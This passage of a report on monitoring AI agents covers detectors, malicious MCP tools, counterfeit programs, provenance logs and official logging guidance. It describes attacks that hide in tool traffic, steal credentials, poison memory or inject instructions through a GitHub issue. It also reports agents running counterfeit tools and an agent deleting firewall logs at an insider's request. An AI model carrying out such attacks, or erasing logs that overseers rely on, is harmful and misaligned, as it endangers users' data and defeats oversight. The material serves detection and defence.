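Another approach is to learn what normal runs look like and flag departures from them. Zavrak describes TraceAegis, which compares each run with learned templates and has a reported F1 score above 0.94. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that are real. TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, so it might suit an agent that repeats a few jobs, but the templates would be hard to provide for a general assistant. Zavrak also cites a detector that was trained on 35,000 synthetic traces and raised false alarms on 66.7% of harmless data.

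### Attacks that one kind of record misses

Some attacks appear clearly in one record and hardly at all in another. The next table gives AUROC scores averaged across King and colleagues' ten detectors, for kinds of attack that were also in the training data.

| Attack | Agent's own records | Kernel records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool secretly copies credentials into a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
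| Planted text manipulates retrieved references | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Tool reads credentials directly | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Attacker manipulates the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

A tool that secretly copies credentials can return a normal answer, which leaves nothing unusual in the transcript. An attack that manipulates references changes only text, so the operating system handles the same kinds of request as usual. Keeping both the transcript and a log of operating system requests gave the best or nearly the best result for all 12 groups of attacks in the study.

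Yuan and colleagues studied malicious tools that leave no evidence in the agent's transcript. They put hidden code into tools from 139 real MCP servers. Each tool kept its original description and returned correct results, while the hidden code stole data, explored the local network or contacted the attacker. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 read the agent's traces and caught between 1% and 3% of these tools, according to a calculation from the published accuracy and false alarm rates. A stronger model would probably do little better with the same traces, because they contain almost no evidence of the attacks.

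Newer models that read the network traffic instead caught many more attacks but also raised many false alarms. GPT-6 Astra caught about 81% of the malicious tools and flagged 28.4% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5 caught about 82% and flagged 26.5%. Computers on a local network routinely send messages to find each other, and both models often mistook these for an intruder's search. ShieldNet uses a much smaller model, which Yuan and colleagues trained on traffic from 30 other servers. It caught 99.6% of the malicious tools and flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones.

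In one case, a tool returned the correct time while also copying the settings of network devices. GPT-4.1 had the network records, which contained dozens of requests to those devices, but classified the run as harmless because the user had asked for the time and received it.

ShieldNet's results apply to tools that run on the agent's own computer and misbehave on every call. ShieldNet would miss a tool that only deleted local files. It also needs to decrypt the traffic, so a company that installs such a monitor has another system that can read its secrets and needs protection. Without decryption, ShieldNet's false alarm rate rose to 89.7%.

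### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph links each of an agent's actions to the data it used. Zavrak's detectors approximated these links by searching each call's arguments for text from earlier responses. The links added little, as a detector without them scored 0.896 and three versions with them scored between 0.891 and 0.917. Provenance may still be useful, because matching words is a crude way to establish where data came from.

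*Agent-Sentry* (2026) uses a provenance graph to decide whether a call may run. The agent submits each call with the sources of its arguments. A classifier allows the call, blocks it or, if the case is unclear, passes it to another check. The system could treat an email address from the user differently from one from a web page. It depends on the agent's software recording the sources while the agent works.

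An ordinary log may not be enough to reconstruct these links. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) explains that a tool-call log contains the calls and their times, but not which data influenced which action. In 12 of 40 successful attacks, the agent recalled harmless decoy facts before sending data out. An investigator who saw that the agent had retrieved several memories before sending an email could not tell from the log alone which memory led it to send the email.

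### Correct results from unsafe runs

Many users judge an agent by whether it completed the task, so they can miss an attack that doesn't stop the agent from completing it. In a recent incident, someone published a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model for finding and removing personal information on a user's own computer, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The copy did the same job but also loaded software to steal information. *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of experiments on this problem.

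In the standard set-up, an agent had a harmless task, such as redacting a document or converting a table, and could choose among three similarly named programs. All three produced the same correct result. One, which the researchers call a functional counterfeit, also did something the task did not permit, such as sending data out or reading an unrelated file. The whole study covered 7,549 trials and 20 model releases.

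A run is a safe success if its result is correct and it has no forbidden effect. Kimi K2.5 gave the correct result in all 75 of its trials in the main comparison but ran the counterfeit in 22 of them, so its task success rate was 100% and its safe success rate was 70.7%.

Xu and colleagues also prove that no judge can find the unsafe runs from the results alone. A safe run and an unsafe run can have the same request, input and output, and a judge who sees only those three things must treat the runs alike. If the two runs are equally likely, no method can identify the unsafe one more than half the time. A more intelligent judge would do no better, because the evidence that distinguishes the runs is in the record of what the program did.

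The researchers got that evidence from a sandbox that recorded each program's effects. Unlike most companies, they had defined the forbidden effect in advance. A company would need to decide which files and network connections each task requires before it could recognise unexpected ones.

The order of the programs also affected the agents' choices. In one experiment, they ran the counterfeit in 27 of 60 trials when it was first in the list and never when it came later. Requiring the agent to compare all the programs eliminated failures when the harmful code was easy to see, and reduced them from 15.7% to 4.2% in programs with more layers of code. Agents can't make this comparison when only one program is available. When the counterfeit was the only option, seven models that had never run it when they had a choice ran it in 55 of 175 trials.

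### Why most alarms may be false

A detector with a low false alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 calls, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

- Real alarms: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- False alarms: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
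- All alarms: 900 + 9,990 = 10,890
- Share that are real: 900 / 10,890 = 8.3%

Staff would need about 900 hours to review all the alarms at five minutes each, and the detector would still have missed 100 attacks. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real.

The next table applies published rates to the same million calls. Researchers measured these rates per session, run or tool, not per call, so the results are only illustrations.

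| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on Zavrak's main dataset | 927 | 70,929 | 1.3% |
| ShieldNet, examining 100 events at a time | 994 | 28,971 | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, reading network traffic | About 820 | 264,735 | 0.3% |

Benchmarks can hide this problem because they often contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a real system would. About 95% of the cases in Yuan and colleagues' benchmark were malicious, so one detector achieved an F1 score of 0.974 by flagging every tool. In a company where one call in a thousand was malicious, 99.9% of that detector's alarms would be false.

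A second detector can reduce false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the company sends all 10,890 flagged calls to another detector, which also catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls. If the two detectors' errors are independent, about 810 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 89% are real. However, the company now misses 190 attacks instead of 100. The gain will be much smaller if both detectors read the same log and wrongly flag the same harmless activity.

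False alarms matter more when the detector can block a call. In the example, automatic blocking would interrupt 9,990 harmless calls. A company might therefore let the detector block only actions such as payments and installations, and send alarms about other calls to staff for review.

### Comparison with a second source

A plausible false value from a trusted service leaves very little evidence. When the weather service reports 14 °C in London instead of 11 °C, the log contains a normal request and response, with no changes to files or permissions.

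Zavrak's results show that small changes can escape detection. One detector caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both a tool's arguments and its results, but only 36.8% of those that changed the arguments alone. Replacing one file path with another may look like normal variation. The detector caught 81.8% of the 77 attacks that changed only the results, but one kind of change in that test was to turn a safety check's answer from true to false, which is probably easier to recognise than a temperature that is wrong by three degrees.

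The company could detect the error by checking a second weather service and raising an alarm when the two temperatures differ by more than a set amount. If uncompromised services often differ by up to two degrees, a limit of two would catch the false 14 °C without raising many false alarms, but it would miss a change of one degree. The comparison also wouldn't show which service is wrong, so the company would need a third source or a person to decide.

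The sources have to be independent, because two weather services that buy their data from the same supplier could repeat the same false temperature. If no second service exists, as with a bank balance, the company may be able to compare the figure with its own record of payments.

The same method can reveal actions missing from a log. *Disclosure Evidence* (2026), a draft technical standard for recording access to data, notes that a hash chain cannot show that a record was never created. If an agent reads a database without going through the company's gateway, the gateway's log contains no entry, and its hash chain remains valid. The draft therefore calls for the data source to provide its own record of access. If the database records 203 reads and the gateway records 200, the company knows that three reads need an explanation.

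Key theft by a router is harder to check this way because copying a key changes neither the request nor the answer. A canary credential can provide the missing evidence, as it did in Liu and colleagues' tests, because the service that accepts the key separately records any use of it. Such credentials should rarely cause false alarms.

### Finding affected systems after an incident

Searching for a known sign of an attack is usually easier than detecting an unknown attack. Once the company in the Berlin example has the harmful library's file hash, it can search every session for an exact match. Almost every match will be a real copy of that file, even if only one session in a million installed it. The search can therefore find a session that would be lost among a general detector's false alarms.

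An exact search will miss other versions of the library and actions that used other files. Investigators then have to work outwards from the first affected system, looking at the connections it made, the files it changed and the credentials it could reach. Wang and colleagues caution that even detailed logs may omit the connection an investigator needs.

Language models may reduce the effort needed to investigate attacks. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) presents ANCHOR, a system in which a language model investigates attacks using operating system records. ANCHOR first selects unusual events from different periods and gives the model information about what is normal on that system. It then carries forward findings that meet a confidence threshold, so the model does not have to start again with each batch of records.

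ANCHOR was better overall than earlier systems at finding signs of compromise and assigning them to attack stages on six datasets from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Investigating a full day of records cost only dollars in model fees. The datasets contain attacks on conventional computer systems, so they do not test whether ANCHOR could trace an agent's action to a poisoned web page or memory.

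## What official guidance and law require, and what organisations do

Most of what governments have published about logging AI agents' activity is advice, and the European Union's main logging duties for AI do not yet apply.

### Advice from five governments

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They describe the document as general material, and it creates no legal duties.

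The agencies recommend checking the source of every third-party component before adding it to an agent, then listing it in a registry of trusted components. They say the agent should use only approved versions of approved tools, and the organisation should keep verifying that these are secure. Like pinning, such a list would have kept out the malicious version of postmark-mcp but would not have detected the change AIR made to a web page.

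A second registry would list the organisation's own agents. Each agent would have its own cryptographic identity, tied to a permitted role, and other systems would refuse any agent or key missing from the registry. This could stop an agent that an employee set up without permission, but not a compromised tool that works through a registered agent. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent, then uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments.

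In another case, a company adds a scheduling component to a customer support agent without reviewing its privileges. The system checks permissions only at startup, so after an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on old approvals. Logging the time of the permission check would reveal this problem, which an entry reading only "permitted" would hide.

The agencies want organisations to log each use of a tool by an agent, the results and the information the agent retrieved. Several independent monitoring systems should compare the agent's reports with system logs. Agents should not be able to write to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. In the agencies' example, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs" at the same time, and the agent does both because it has permission.

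The guidance doesn't set a log format or retention period, or rank its many recommendations, so two companies could both say they follow it and keep very different records.

### How the advice changed in seven months

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (October 2025) covers the AI supply chain more broadly. It mostly assumes that an organisation knows its suppliers and can negotiate with them.

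| | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Data, models, software, hardware and services that an organisation obtains | Agents and their tools, data and permissions |
| Outside suppliers | Assess their security and set terms in contracts | Keep a registry and approve specific tools and versions |
| Integrity | Verify data and models with checksums and signatures | Keep verifying tools and check their responses |
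| Records | Software inventory, with logging mentioned only for infrastructure | Tool use, retrieved information, permission changes and the agent's activity |

The earlier guidance suggests contract terms that give customers audit rights, restrict the use of their data for training and divide security responsibilities, while the later guidance contains little about such terms. An organisation needs both kinds of advice. A contract can require a supplier to hand over its records, which a list of approved tools cannot do, but it doesn't help when an agent starts using a tool from an unknown provider in the middle of a task.

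### NIST's unfinished work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two relevant projects. One adapts SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI through overlays, which are versions of the catalogue each tailored to one kind of system. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, but most private companies can choose whether to follow it.

NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still lists the overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposals. NIST last updated the page on 20 October 2026, when it renamed the project to comply with an executive order that replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

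In a January outline, NIST (2026) put the agent volume last in a series of five and planned to finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources. Drafts of the first two volumes were due by the end of June 2026, but in October the project page had only the outline.

NIST's outline covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants. Its proposed controls include event logging, regular review of audit records, provenance tracking, and checks that components are authentic. These would all be useful for agents, but NIST has not yet explained how an organisation should apply them when a web page can change what an agent does next.

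The other project concerns agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way. They also asked how to ensure that whoever authorised an action cannot later plausibly deny it (non-repudiation).

Their proposed scope excludes retrieval-augmented generation, and the first phase will not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, so it omits some of the attacks that matter most here. It does include the Model Context Protocol and tracking where an agent's input came from. Tracking input may be more useful against a compromised source than the work on identity, because an identity record can establish which agent made a payment, but an investigator also needs to know which page prompted it.

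*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. In one, two industry coalitions called for durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did (Kotz, *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*). NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project, offers a summary of the responses on its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page and still invites comments there. It has not yet published its planned practice guide.

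NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the project's staff that draws on the responses, describes common bad habits. Many people, for example, share their own passwords with agents. A service's log then shows the person's account whether the person or the agent acted. The post recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials that expire quickly.

The post also warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. This weakens the log as evidence, because an entry marked "user approved" may not mean that the user read the request. Asking for fewer approvals might therefore make each recorded approval more meaningful.

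### OWASP's list

In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, published a list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Introducing its fourth entry, "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that systems built on the Model Context Protocol, and on A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, revealed "how easily runtime components could be poisoned".

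In one attack through GitHub's MCP server, the attacker put instructions in a public issue for a developer's agent to read. The server was genuine, so neither a list of approved servers nor a signature check would have stopped the attack.

SC Media reports that OWASP recommends signed component descriptions, inventories, strict allowlists, isolated execution and a "kill switch" for compromised tools. The switch lets an operator turn off a compromised tool everywhere at once, but the operator still needs good records to find out what the tool did beforehand.

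More than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to the list, according to OWASP (2025). It reflects their judgement of the most serious risks, informed by real incidents, but does not measure how often each kind of attack happens. Organisations can choose whether to follow it.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but its logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what they do, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone can have a loan. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An AI agent that books travel or writes code would usually be in neither group, so these duties would not apply to its operator.

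The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or commissions one, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
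| 26 | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control, normally for at least six months, and monitor the system |

An amendment postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Until the duties apply, a company that keeps no such logs does not breach these articles, although other laws may already require records, for example in banking.

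### Whether the required logs would reveal a compromised service

Suppose a recruitment system asks an outside service to confirm each applicant's degree. An attacker breaks into the service and makes it report that some genuine degrees are false. The recruitment system is high-risk, so Article 12 would apply.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. A provider might decide that the service's answers are relevant and log each of them, or might log only the time, the applicant and the final score and argue that this was enough.

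The Act does not clearly require the first log, although it is more useful. An investigator could use it to list every applicant whom the system rejected after the service reported a false degree. The investigator could not tell from the second log whether a low score came from the service, the model or a weak application.

The EU AI Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must include the period of use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Naming the database would help an investigator if someone had tampered with it. But the Act does not require a copy of the database entry, so the log might not show what the attacker had changed.

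Keeping logs for six months would have covered the time between the leak of LiteLLM's master key and its first known use. But if an agent first acted on a false memory in the eighth month after storing it, the logs from when it was stored would be gone unless the company had chosen to keep them longer.

### What surveys can and cannot establish

In its 2025 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate cites survey findings that about 65% of organisations had been affected by an AI-related data leak, 13% had reported breaches of their AI systems, and about 25% had been victims of AI data poisoning. These figures are easy to misread because the guidance does not name the surveys or give their sponsors, sample sizes or questions.

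The first two figures may be compatible if they came from different questions. An employee who pastes a client's file into a chatbot could cause an "AI-related data leak" without anyone breaching an AI system. The poisoning figure is harder to interpret, since the same guidance says poisoning can be difficult to detect. Some respondents may have counted suspected or failed attacks.

Token Security, which sells tools for managing the identities of AI agents, commissioned a survey on agents from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Sponsors can influence a survey through their choice of questions. The answers may still be accurate, but Token Security's commercial interest is a reason to read the exact questions and check who answered them before relying on a headline percentage.

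Even an independent survey can count only the attacks that companies know about. Suppose that 30 companies are attacked during the year in each of two groups of 100. In the group with good logs, 20 of those companies discover the attack, but in the group with poor logs, only five do. The survey would find attack rates of 20% and 5%, and a careless reader might conclude that logging makes attacks more likely.

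Asking companies whether they log their agents' actions has a similar weakness. A company could truthfully answer yes if it stores the name of each tool and the time of each call but none of the text. Its staff may not realise these records are inadequate until they have to investigate an attack.

Direct observation avoids some of these problems. Wiz's scan of LiteLLM gateways and the decoy experiment with routers both recorded how systems were set up, without relying on their owners' answers. Neither sample represents all companies, since the scan included only gateways reachable from the internet and the experiment included only sessions that reached a decoy.

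An auditor could test a company's logs with a drill. The auditor would install a harmless test package on a few machines, give the security team the package's hash, and ask which agents had used it and which keys those agents could reach. The time the team took and the number of machines it missed would be better evidence than answers to a questionnaire.

### The cost of fuller records

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends comprehensive logs but acknowledges that they can become very large and much of their content may be repetitive or irrelevant. It advises organisations to use storage-efficient methods that do not lose critical information. Storing each distinct text only once would save space, but it would not reduce the time staff spend reviewing alarms, which is probably the larger burden for many companies.

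Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping everything. A recruitment log could contain applicants' full CVs, including those of people who were never hired. EU data protection law requires companies to limit how much personal data they keep and for how long. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise, so companies cannot treat it as permission to keep all text indefinitely.

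Full logs can also leak secrets. The staff who wrote NIST's post list logs among the places where people leave API keys unprotected.

A company that keeps too few logs may be unable to tell, after an attack, which sessions used a compromised service. It may then have to replace every key and notify every customer whose data the service could have received. The case for keeping full-text logs for a limited time seems strong for agents that can make payments or read sensitive files. It is weaker for an agent that only searches public pages and holds no credentials.

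### Records that only the supplier can keep

The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". In the recruitment example, neither controls the degree service's internal records. The deployer's log might contain the false answers, but it could not show how the attacker changed them or when the break-in began.

Article 25 addresses part of this gap. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its own duties, which could include access to logs. But the requirement does not apply to suppliers that publish tools under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply general-purpose AI models. It therefore probably does not cover many public MCP servers,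 or the open-source version of a gateway such as LiteLLM.

The deployer's options depend on who runs each part of the system:

| Arrangement | What the deployer can record | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer runs the agent | Prompts, tool calls, responses and permission decisions | Records of what outside services did after each call |
| Vendor runs the agent | Changes in the deployer's own systems, plus any logs the vendor exports | The full conversation and all tool calls |
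| Deployer pays for an outside service | Requests and responses | The service's access records and a list of its own suppliers |
| Deployer installs a free tool from a stranger | Calls, file hashes and, if the tool runs locally, its network traffic | Usually nothing it can realistically obtain |

When a vendor runs the agent, the deployer should agree on log exports before signing the contract. The contract could state which fields the vendor must record, how long it must keep the logs and how quickly it must hand them over after an incident. Receiving copies continuously is safer than requesting them later, because an attacker who breaks into the vendor's systems may delete the originals.

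The contract should also require the supplier to report any compromise of its systems. Customers may have no other way to find out, especially if the attacker copied data without changing any answers. Suppliers have a reason to delay such reports, and audit rights give customers some way to check.

Large customers can often negotiate these terms, but a small company on a standard subscription probably cannot, and nobody can negotiate with an anonymous publisher of a free skill. In those cases, the company has to rely on its own records and limit what the service can reach. For example, if it uses a vendor's agent to pay invoices but cannot get the agent's logs, it could give the agent a separate bank account with a low spending limit. The bank's records would then show every payment, and the limit would cap the loss even if the company never learned which outside source had caused it.
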